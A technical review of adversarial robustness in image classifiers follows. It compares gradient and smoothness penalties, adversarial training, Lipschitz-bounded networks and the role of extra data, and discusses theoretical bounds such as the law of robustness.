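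As in the formula of Bungert and colleagues, the boundary mass averaged over thresholds equals the average gap between the highest and lowest scores in each epsilon-ball. For polynomials, finding these extremes is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues avoid the search by adding one coordinate, a, to the input, giving a polynomial Q(x, a) that equals the ordinary score when a is 0. When a is positive, Q(x, a) should be at least the highest score within distance a of x, and when a is negative, it should be at most the lowest score within distance |a|. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing this construction.

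One condition on the slopes is enough to make Q a valid bound:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Along the straight path from (x, ε) to (y, 0), where y is within ε of x, moving towards y can raise Q, but lowering the second coordinate, a, reduces Q by at least as much. Q therefore never rises along the path, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, ε). The same argument from (x, −ε) gives the lower bound.

The condition still permits a sharp decision boundary. If g rises steeply from 0 to 1, then the score Q(x, a) = g(x₁ + a) satisfies it exactly, because the slopes in x₁ and a both equal g′(x₁ + a). A Lipschitz bound would rule out this score, but the gap between Q(x, ε) and Q(x, −ε) is large only for inputs within about ε of the boundary.

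The training labels contain no distances, so the method must find a suitable Q indirectly. It minimises the average error of Q(x, 0) while keeping the average gap between Q(x, ε) and Q(x, −ε) to at most a constant times Kε and the average squared violation of the slope condition extremely small. The problem is convex in the polynomial's coefficients. A good solution exists because one can take any classifier in the comparison class, move its boundary outwards or inwards by an amount a, and then smooth and truncate the result.

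Smoothing and the Harnack inequality apply to the slope condition as they did to the gradient excess. P denotes the smoothed Q. Outside a set of inputs with probability at most Kε/4, the violation is at most 1 throughout the ball, so all scores in the ball lie between P(x, −ε) − ε and P(x, ε) + ε. A threshold outside this interval gives the whole ball the same label. The interval's average length is at most a constant times Kε, so a random threshold is unlikely to fall inside it.

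A random threshold gives low error and low boundary mass on average, but there may be no single threshold that gives both. The method therefore picks three thresholds and divides the space into parallel strips, each using one of the three. The strips have up to 24 borders, which add at most about 19ε to the boundary mass.

The final classifier has a boundary mass of at most a constant times Kε, and its error is within τ of the best in the comparison class. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time is

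d^(K²/τ² + K⁴ε²/τ⁴).

When Kε is at most of order τ, the first term dominates, so the running time matches a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that need not produce a stable classifier. Requiring stability therefore adds little to the running time in this case.

That much computation is far beyond any computer. With K = 1 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is about 100 even without constants and logarithmic factors, and 3,072¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁴⁹. The stability bound is also loose, since the allowance for strip borders alone exceeds 1 once ε is above 0.053. The theorem shows that an average constraint can lead to stable labels, but it doesn't give a training method for image classifiers.

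### Beyond Gaussian data

The proofs assume a Gaussian distribution so that smoothing leaves the distribution unchanged and polynomials can approximate the smoothed functions. Lange and colleagues extend the classifier result to strongly log-concave distributions with unit variance in every direction, if an approximation theorem announced by Bizeul and Klartag in September 2026 holds. These distributions have a single peak, so the extension does not cover data in well-separated clusters.

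Images near a thin manifold also have very little variance in most directions. Stretching those directions could equalize the variances, but it would also turn a small epsilon-ball into a long ellipsoid, with its longest axes in the off-manifold directions. The theorem would then have to cover much larger perturbations.

Without assumptions about the distribution, learning can require exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues consider data spread evenly over exponentially many points that are far apart. Any labeling of these points is stable around each of them, so a learner can't infer the labels of some points from the labels of others.

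*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) studies the easier problem of repairing an existing classifier, such as one that a bank has bought to decide on loans. According to Lange and colleagues, the paper's algorithm takes a classifier that supposedly has small boundary mass and either rejects it or returns a similar one whose boundary mass is small. The algorithm works for any data distribution, but the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of √d, which is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 0.5 would fall to about 0.009.

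Randomized smoothing suggests why the factor is √d. If we know only that a classifier is stable within distance R of x, we can predict its labels on noisy copies of x only when they stay within R. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has length about σ√d, so σ can be at most about R/√d, and the majority vote over noisy copies is then guaranteed not to change only within a few multiples of σ from x. With Gaussian data, the noise can be much larger, because a noisy copy of a typical input is itself a typical input. If the boundary mass is at most Kε at every ε, noise changes the label with probability at most a constant times Kσ, regardless of d.

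## Does training for average smoothness produce stable networks?

Penalising the gradient makes networks much more stable than ordinary training does, but adversarial training usually makes them even more stable in like-for-like comparisons. The guarantees in the previous section require Gaussian data and impossible amounts of computation, so for images the evidence comes from experiments. The strength of that evidence depends on the attacks researchers used to test the networks.

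### Jin and Rinard's loss

Different CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for the graph sum to compare them usefully, so Jin and Rinard compare only pairs made from the same image. For each training image x, they take a random corner x⁺ of the l-infinity ball and the opposite corner x⁻. All such pairs are equally far apart, so the graph sum's weights drop out. What remains is a smoothness term,

(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))²,

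averaged over the images in a batch. For small steps, as noted earlier, this estimates the squared gradient over all directions.

A further term penalises changes in which ReLUs are active. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the inputs to one ReLU at the two corners, the unit switches when one is positive and the other negative. The number of switched units is constant under almost any tiny change to the weights, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Jin and Rinard therefore penalise a smoother quantity,

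|tanh(8z⁺) − tanh(8z⁻)|.

This is almost 2 for inputs of 0.5 and −0.5, and below 0.001 for inputs of 0.5 and 1. It is 0.28 for inputs of 0.05 and 0.1, even though the unit is active at both, so the penalty also pushes units away from their switching points.

The full loss adds both terms to the classification loss and weight decay. Over 100 epochs, epsilon rises from 2/255 to 8/255 and the weights of the two terms rise tenfold. Training never searches for an adversarial example, and each image needs only two extra evaluations of the network.

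### Results on CIFAR-10

Jin and Rinard trained a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, and tested it at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its accuracy was 69.95% on clean images, 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack. Madry and colleagues had reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD with adversarial training, but on a much wider network. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench is a closer match, with 83.83% clean accuracy and 46.34% under AutoAttack. The smoothness-trained network is about fourteen points less accurate than that one on clean images and about nine points less accurate under AutoAttack.

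The same network kept 57.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 0.5. Maini and colleagues, who trained adversarially on several norms at once, reached 66.0%.

Training with Jin and Rinard's method took 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for PGD training. They took the 80-hour figure from another paper, so the gap also reflects differences in network and training schedule. Their method evaluates the network three times per image, while training with seven-step PGD takes about eight passes. This accounts for less than a factor of 3 in the roughly 27-fold difference in training time.

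They also trained a much smaller network, with two convolutional layers, for which a solver can check the whole epsilon-ball. The solver proved that 21.04% of test images were classified correctly throughout the ball at 8/255, the only result that a stronger attack cannot lower. Keeping the same ReLUs active makes such proofs easier because the solver has fewer cases to check.

The paper's first version reported 90.91% clean accuracy and 70.08% robust accuracy against 200-step PGD with ten restarts. The second version reported 40% robust accuracy against an adaptive PGD attack, designed with the defence in mind. The method also changed between versions, so the attack may not explain the whole drop. The first version's smoothness term compared different images in a batch, weighting each pair by the inverse of its squared distance.

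Still, 70% looks implausible in hindsight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with bounded slopes, puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, a result that required adversarial training with 300 million generated images. A three-hour run on 50,000 images probably did not come within four points of that. It is more likely that PGD failed to find some adversarial examples.

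### How weak attacks flatter smoothness penalties

Most attacks start at or near the image and climb the gradient of the loss. A smoothness penalty reduces the gradient there, so it can hinder the attack without moving the decision boundary. This effect is known as gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many defences relied on it and that stronger attacks later broke them.

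One cause is a loss that is flat at the image and steep a short distance away, as in networks that collapse during FGSM training. Another is overconfidence. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the gap between the scores, multiplied by the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. If that probability is one in a million, the loss gradient is a million times smaller than the gradient of the gap, but the label is no more stable. PGD for l-infinity perturbations uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop it. But rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

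Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report figures that fit this explanation. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.25% accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 at the images where the attack failed and 3,021 where it succeeded. They took this difference as a sign that small gradients accompany robustness. But AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the labels at those images were unstable, and the small gradients had only kept PGD from changing them.

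A penalty can also shrink the scores along with their slopes. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, prove that no perturbation of size up to ε changes a correct label if

(g − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≥ ε.

Here ℓ is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, g is how far ℓ must rise before the label changes, and ω(ε) is the largest error of the first-order approximation to ℓ over steps of size ε. Rescaling the scores multiplies all three by the same factor, so the guarantee doesn't change. This is relevant to defensive distillation, an early defence that could shrink gradients by flattening the network's output probabilities. Its proponents claimed it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against it every time.

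AutoAttack guards against these failures by combining attacks that use several objectives with one that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein retested 49 defences when they introduced it, and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

Researchers can also weaken an attack by accident. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) report that in preliminary experiments they left their smoothness penalty in the loss that the attack maximized. The attack then worked partly to increase the penalty instead of to change the label, which made the networks appear far more robust than they were.

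### Penalties on the input gradient

Gradient penalties are much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced one in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation because the loss includes a gradient, which training has to differentiate again.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used such a penalty to improve adversarial robustness. The penalised networks resisted transferred adversarial examples, which an attacker makes for one network and then tries on another. Transferred examples are a weak test of robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked one of their own gradient-penalised networks at 4/255, its accuracy was 63.59% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, but 54% under PGD aimed at the network itself and 51.58% under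 AutoAttack.

A related group of methods penalises the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of all class scores. Unlike the loss gradient, the Jacobian doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident. Computing it in full takes one backward pass per class, but Hoffman and colleagues estimate its size from random combinations of the scores. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, earlier work on gradient and Jacobian penalties either was inconclusive or gave poor results on large data sets such as ImageNet.

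Finlay and Oberman reduced the computation needed for the gradient penalty by replacing the second differentiation with a small step from the image in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They penalise the squared rise per unit of distance. For l-infinity perturbations, the step changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 0.0002, roughly 170 times less than 8/255, so the penalty gives little information about the loss in the rest of the ball.

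The robustness test of a ResNeXt-34 used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the best result of four attacks for each image, including one attack that didn't use gradients. With the gradient penalty, the network had 41.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 91.0% clean accuracy after 5.15 hours of training. With adversarial training at 8/255, it had 54.0% robust accuracy and 83.7% clean accuracy after 12.10 hours.

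Adversarial training at the smaller radius of 2/255 did better on every measure except time, which is evidence against the trade-off that the clean accuracy suggests. It had 93.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, and it led at 2/255 by 83.2% to 81.5%. Training took 10.82 hours.

Finlay and Oberman's most heavily penalised network needed a larger average l2 perturbation to misclassify an image than the adversarially trained one did, 0.81 against 0.74. This comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because the adversarial training had targeted l-infinity perturbations. On ImageNet, an l2 penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) from about 10% to 47% under perturbations of size 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4%.

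### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results with nearly the same penalty. They minimise a weighted sum of the classification loss and ε times the l1 norm of its gradient. With equal weights, the sum would approximate the adversarial training loss for small ε. They evaluate the norm only at unaltered images and, unlike Finlay and Oberman, don't square it.

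The main network is a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The table compares the penalty with adversarial training that uses three PGD steps. All values are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, with perturbation sizes of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data set and network | Penalty, robust | Penalty, clean | Adversarial training, robust | Adversarial training, clean |
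|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Swin Transformer | 51.58 | 77.78 | 56.12 | 77.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GeLU | 30.00 | 60.34 | 32.64 | 59.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ReLU | 6.82 | 16.94 | 31.60 | 59.46 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 39.60 | 77.74 | 42.05 | 69.81 |

The penalty needs five passes through the network per batch instead of eight, and training the Swin Transformer with it took 63% as long as adversarial training. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

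The result does not seem to depend on a weak attack. Doubling the iterations of most of AutoAttack's components lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the perturbations grew, which is expected if the attacks are working.

The results depended heavily on the activation function. With GeLU, a smooth function shaped much like ReLU, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training on a ResNet-50, but with ReLU even the clean accuracy collapsed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps as units switch, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains the gradient isn't guaranteed to work. Finlay and Oberman did train ReLU networks successfully, though. A high initial learning rate could also ruin training, even on smooth networks.

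The penalty and single-step adversarial training (FGSM) rely on the same first-order approximation, but only FGSM training collapsed on the Swin Transformer. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. This is probably because FGSM training constrains only the loss at the end of the step, not the slope at the image.

### Which comparisons are fair

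The Swin Transformer comparison is the best controlled. Both methods started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, training recipe and attack, and their clean accuracies are nearly equal. The 4.5-point gap at 4/255 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy under attack the penalty loses relative to adversarial training, while using a third less computation. The gap shrinks to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, although adversarial training might have done better at these radii with a smaller training radius.

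On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained baseline is weak, with robust and clean accuracy well below those of a similar network in PRBench. The gradient penalty trails that PRBench network by nearly seven points on robust accuracy and six on clean accuracy. It still beats Jin and Rinard's method on the same architecture, by 2.7 points under AutoAttack and 7.8 points on clean images. This is only a rough comparison of the two penalties, because one network was trained for 300 epochs and the other for 100.

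### Random neighbours again

Khan and colleagues return to random perturbations, adding Gaussian noise to each training image and penalising the network if its internal features move by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the distance the image moved. Unlike a squared-gradient penalty, this one is zero whenever the features stay within that limit. It requires one extra forward pass.

On datasets other than MNIST, the penalty gave ordinary softmax classifiers almost no extra robustness, apart from some improvement at small perturbations. A different final layer, which stores one typical image per class and assigns each input to the class whose image is closest in the network's feature space, helped more. Combined with the penalty, it kept about 53% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at epsilon = 0.20, where every network without the penalty was near zero. On CIFAR-10, however, the average l2 distance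 to an adversarial example under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

The networks did not satisfy the constraint even at the sampled points. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the random pairs exceeded the limit of L = 0.032, and the average ratio was 0.081. Making the penalty ten times heavier cut violations to 40% but reduced clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. These were small networks, tested without AutoAttack, so the results are weak evidence about what a larger network could achieve.

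### Smoothness as the cause

The ImageNet results are good evidence that flattening the loss at natural images can make a network stable. The training used no perturbed images, yet accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 51.58%.

But average smoothness does not determine how stable a network is. The penalised Swin Transformer and the adversarially trained one had the same average l2 gradient norm at natural images, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their average curvature was also nearly the same, but their robust accuracies differed by 4.5 points. The gradient norms varied more between images in the penalised network, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.44, so it had more images with unusually steep gradients despite the equal average.

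Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network as an attack moved away from the clean images. They suggest that this network had overfitted to those images, becoming smooth at the points where training measured the slope and less so nearby. Their test of applying the penalty at adversarial examples rather than clean images supports this explanation. One epoch of such training, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave 56.49%, slightly above the original 56.12%.

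Penalizing only the gradient's direction also produced considerable robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate the gradients of its class scores on the edges of objects in the image, with no penalty on their size, and it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gradients may have shrunk as a side effect, so this doesn't prove a separate cause, but it makes a simple explanation based on average slope less convincing.

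In Jin and Rinard's experiments, the smoothness term alone gave 20.11% robust accuracy and the activation term alone gave 24.87%, compared with 40.54% under PGD for the two together. At least half of the benefit therefore depends on a term that doesn't measure the change in the output. This fits the small-epsilon analysis, in which a gentle slope at the image limits the change in the output over a step of 8/255 only if the network is nearly linear over that distance. However, the activation term may also flatten the network, and the smoothness term might have done better alone with more weight.

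None of these penalties isolates smoothness along the data manifold. The closest is the smoothness term in the first version of Jin and Rinard's paper, which compared different images and gave 22% accuracy under PGD without the activation term. At the distances between CIFAR-10 images, such a term probably measures how widely the scores are spread and gives little information about their slope along the manifold. The 22% may also be too high, because the network was never tested against AutoAttack.

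### Networks with a built-in bound

Adversarial training targets the worst case directly, but its inner search finds only a lower bound on the worst loss. A network with a known Lipschitz constant has a guaranteed limit on its slope at every input, which rules out the spikes that an average can miss.

Brau and colleagues explain how to build a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is enough that no layer stretches distances. A ReLU never stretches them, and a linear layer doesn't if its largest singular value is at most 1. A penalty during training enforces this limit only approximately. Most recent methods instead compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives a matrix within the limit. For example, for any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of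 θ − θᵀ is orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths.

If the list of scores moves by at most one unit per unit of l2 distance, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2. An input whose top score leads by M therefore keeps its label for every step shorter than

M/√2.

Computing this certificate takes one ordinary evaluation of the network. The top score's lead is little evidence of stability unless we also know how quickly it can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the top score leads by 10.2, but that lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. In the Lipschitz-bounded network, the lead is only 0.34, yet the prediction is certified to hold within a distance of about 0.24.

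A network that gives every input nearly the same scores satisfies the bound, but its certified radii are close to zero. Training therefore also has to widen the correct class's lead, for example by penalising any image whose lead is less than √2 times the desired radius.

Certified accuracy is not directly comparable with the uncertified 74% record, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The norms also usually differ. A certified l2 radius of 0.24 covers l-infinity perturbations only up to about 1.1/255. Covering 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 1.74 and a lead of about 2.5. For the same reason, the 21.04% that Jin and Rinard verified at 8/255 is not comparable with certified accuracies at small l2 radii.

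Requiring a Lipschitz bound also rules out some of the best architectures. Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. The Swin Transformer does well under attack, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The main advantage of Lipschitz-bounded networks over randomized smoothing is speed, because randomized smoothing needs many noisy evaluations per input. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of a street scene. These networks were about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing for comparable certificates.

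A certificate can be wrong if the code that computes it is flawed. A common method estimates a layer's largest singular value by repeated multiplication and approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

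## Do more data and larger models help by making classifiers smoother?

Extra training images have raised robust accuracy considerably, but mostly in networks that were also trained against worst-case perturbations, so the gains are weak evidence for average smoothness. Jin and Rinard argue that dense samples lead to smoothness and stability. As evidence, they cite the four most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), all of which they say used a much larger set of unlabelled images.

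### Two experiments with unlabelled images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to guess labels for 500,000 similar images from the web. They then trained a new network on both sets with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the largest change in the predicted probabilities within the epsilon-ball.

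Under their strongest attack at 8/255, this network kept 62.5% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Part of the gain came from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. If the same share of correctly classified images had withstood the attack as with TRADES, robust accuracy would have been about 58.5%, so about 4 of the 7 points came from greater stability. Returns diminished quickly, with 100,000 extra images giving about half the benefit of 500,000.

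Extra images helped almost as much with guessed labels as with true ones. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, adding 531,000 images raised robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with true labels.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) explain why labels matter so little. They bound adversarial risk by the sum of the ordinary risk and a "smoothness loss" that requires no labels to estimate. For predicted labels, this loss is the boundary mass, which measures the worst case around each input and has little to do with average gradients.

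With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best supervised method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and true labels for those images would have given 55.5%. In another test, almost half of the guessed labels were wrong, yet the network still beat the purely supervised methods by 6.3 points. Apparently, adversarial training can make a network more stable around an image even when the image is mislabelled.

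Uesato and colleagues got weaker results with web images. For a 34-layer network, 200,000 web images gave 53.35% accuracy under a stronger attack, compared with 52.58% for TRADES without them. With 500,000 images, accuracy fell to 48.99%, which they attribute to irrelevant pictures. Their networks also had low robust accuracy even on the training images, so they tried deeper ones. A 106-layer network reached 56.30%, so most of the improvement over TRADES came with the extra depth.

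### Whether smoothness explains the gain

As a control, Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same 550,000 images without adversarial training. It reached 96.4% clean accuracy, the highest in their comparison, but 0% under attack. This is evidence that extra images alone are not enough for robustness.

The control had no smoothness penalty either, so dense data might still help when training favours smooth functions. Their experiment with random noise tests that idea better. They penalised the average change in the predicted probabilities under Gaussian noise, and the final classifier took a vote over noisy copies of each image. The extra images raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. More data can therefore improve stability without a search for the worst perturbation, but the guarantee depends on the vote. To test Jin and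 Rinard's argument directly, one could train with a smoothness penalty alone, add images, and measure both the gradients and the robust accuracy.

The four networks that Jin and Rinard cite cannot settle the question, because all four were trained adversarially. The description of their data is also inaccurate. Carmon and colleagues' extra set was ten times as large as the original, and Uesato and colleagues' best network used one four times as large, so neither was orders of magnitude larger. A third network, by Hendrycks and colleagues, was first trained on ImageNet with its labels.

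Jin and Rinard's fourth network came from Wang and colleagues, but in one of Croce and Hein's tables, fourth place goes to a network by Rice, Wong and Kolter. Instead of using extra data, they stopped adversarial training before robust accuracy on new images began to fall. Under one of AutoAttack's attacks, its accuracy was 53.43%, compared with 54.94% for Hendrycks and colleagues' network and 59.54% for Carmon and colleagues'.

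The 74% record on CIFAR-10, with its 300 million generated images, also relied on adversarial training, so it doesn't isolate smoothness either.

### Robust learning may simply need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation of why more data helps. They prove that, in a simple setting, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training method.

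The data form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one per class, centred at θ and −θ. Suppose that d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 5. We learn a linear score by flipping the sign of the examples from the second class and using the average of all examples as the weights.

With a single training example, the typical error in each weight is five times the weight's true size. Ordinary accuracy is still nearly perfect because the errors mostly cancel. A new input from the first class has an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. An l-infinity attack with epsilon = 0.5 moves the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, which don't cancel. This shift is about 20,000, enough to change nearly every label. With 100 examples, the errors are ten times smaller and the attack moves the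 score by only about 5,000, so almost every label stays the same.

When the noise is of order d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy takes about ε²√d examples. Schmidt et al. show that no learning method can reduce that number by more than a factor of about log d. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both prove that the additional examples need no labels. The missing labels can be guessed, and the guesses are right often enough that wrong ones mainly shorten the average without changing its direction much.

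More data makes the classifier smoother in this example. The l2 norm of the gradient falls from about 510 to 112, while the average score stays the same. The gradient shrinks because averaging removes errors from the weights. The samples are still far from dense, since 100 points cannot cover 10,000 dimensions. But a linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so its average and steepest slopes are equal.

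A suitable network can reduce the data needed for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. To become robust on these inputs, a linear classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If it first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, it needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. This may be why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

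The shortage of data is clearer on CIFAR-10. Under attack, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified almost all training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so its stability, more than its accuracy, failed to carry over to new images. But more data doesn't always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes settings in which extra training examples make adversarially trained networks less accurate on unaltered inputs.

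### How dense samples can be

Jin and Rinard's own estimate suggests that the full image space cannot be sampled densely. They suppose that each image covers a ball of radius 0.25, about one standard deviation of the pixel values. In the l-infinity norm, this ball is a cube of side 0.5, and filling a cube of side 1 in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ such cubes. Filling even 16 dimensions would take 65,536 images, more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. At the attack radius of 8/255, filling the cube takes 16ᵈ images, so 50,000 images can fill only three dimensions and 300 million can fill seven.

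If images lie on a manifold, fewer samples are needed, because they have to cover only the manifold and not the whole input space. If the manifold were a flat 20-dimensional cube of side 1, about a million well-placed images would cover it at radius 0.25. But the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are only 0.212 apart, so a ball of that radius can contain images from two classes. Covering the same cube at radius 8/255 would take about 10²⁴ images.

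Adding data also reduces the distance between neighbours very slowly. In 20 dimensions, this distance is proportional to n^(−1/20) for n samples. The images that Carmon and colleagues added would shorten it by about 11%, and 300 million images would shorten it by about 35%. Extra images are therefore unlikely to have helped by making the samples dense. Even dense samples would leave off-manifold directions uncontrolled. With a fixed set of labels, ordinary Laplacian learning would also collapse to a nearly constant score.

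Morris and colleagues need even more samples to guarantee that adversarial training finds a boundary close to the Bayes boundary. The number grows like ε^(−Cd), where C is between 1.5 and 3 depending on how smooth the boundary is and how the proof controls sampling errors. In 20 dimensions with ε = 8/255, the smallest of these exponents gives about 10⁴⁵ samples, before constants. They hope that enough samples to reach every ball of radius ε would suffice, but that is still about 10³⁰. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but useful robustness clearly takes far less data.

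### The law of robustness

Larger models could help for a different reason, which is that fitting many examples with a gentle score takes many parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

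up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the fit. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas fitting the labels without regard to slope requires only about n.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any score with a limited slope stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. The chance that a given score with Lipschitz constant L fits all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different scores, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

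For a model of fixed size, the law implies that more data makes a smooth fit harder. Four times as many noisy examples double the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. If the network fits the noise, the model therefore has to grow with the data to stay equally smooth. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite Rice, Wong and Kolter's work on early stopping as support.

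The law does not apply to average smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a score can fit the data with an exponentially small mean squared gradient. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, and the score has a bump of radius 1 around each of 50,000 training points. Each bump covers less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the sphere, so the score is flat on nearly all of it. As with the spikes in the unit cube, narrower bumps would raise the Lipschitz constant but keep the mean squared gradient negligible.

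Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is 15 to 150.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. This prediction assumes that the data's effective dimension is in the thousands. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would lower the prediction to about 560 million parameters.

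### Extensions of the law

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the strong assumption of isoperimetry. For any distribution on a bounded region, one of its bounds on the Lipschitz constant grows like n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. As samples become denser, points with different noisy labels come closer together, so a score that fits both must be steeper between them. When a model fits noisy labels, denser samples therefore have the opposite effect from the one Jin and Rinard expect. The effect is small in high dimensions. For 50,000 samples in 20 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.7.

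*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends Bubeck and Sellke's law to distributions with heavier tails. The full bound holds as long as a measure of the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. Beyond that point, the bound weakens and requires only about n√d parameters for a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Peter constructs a case in which this weakening occurs. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n√d is about 2.8 million, while nd is about 154 million.

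Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained and the others stay random. In the setting they studied, these models are not robust at any size.

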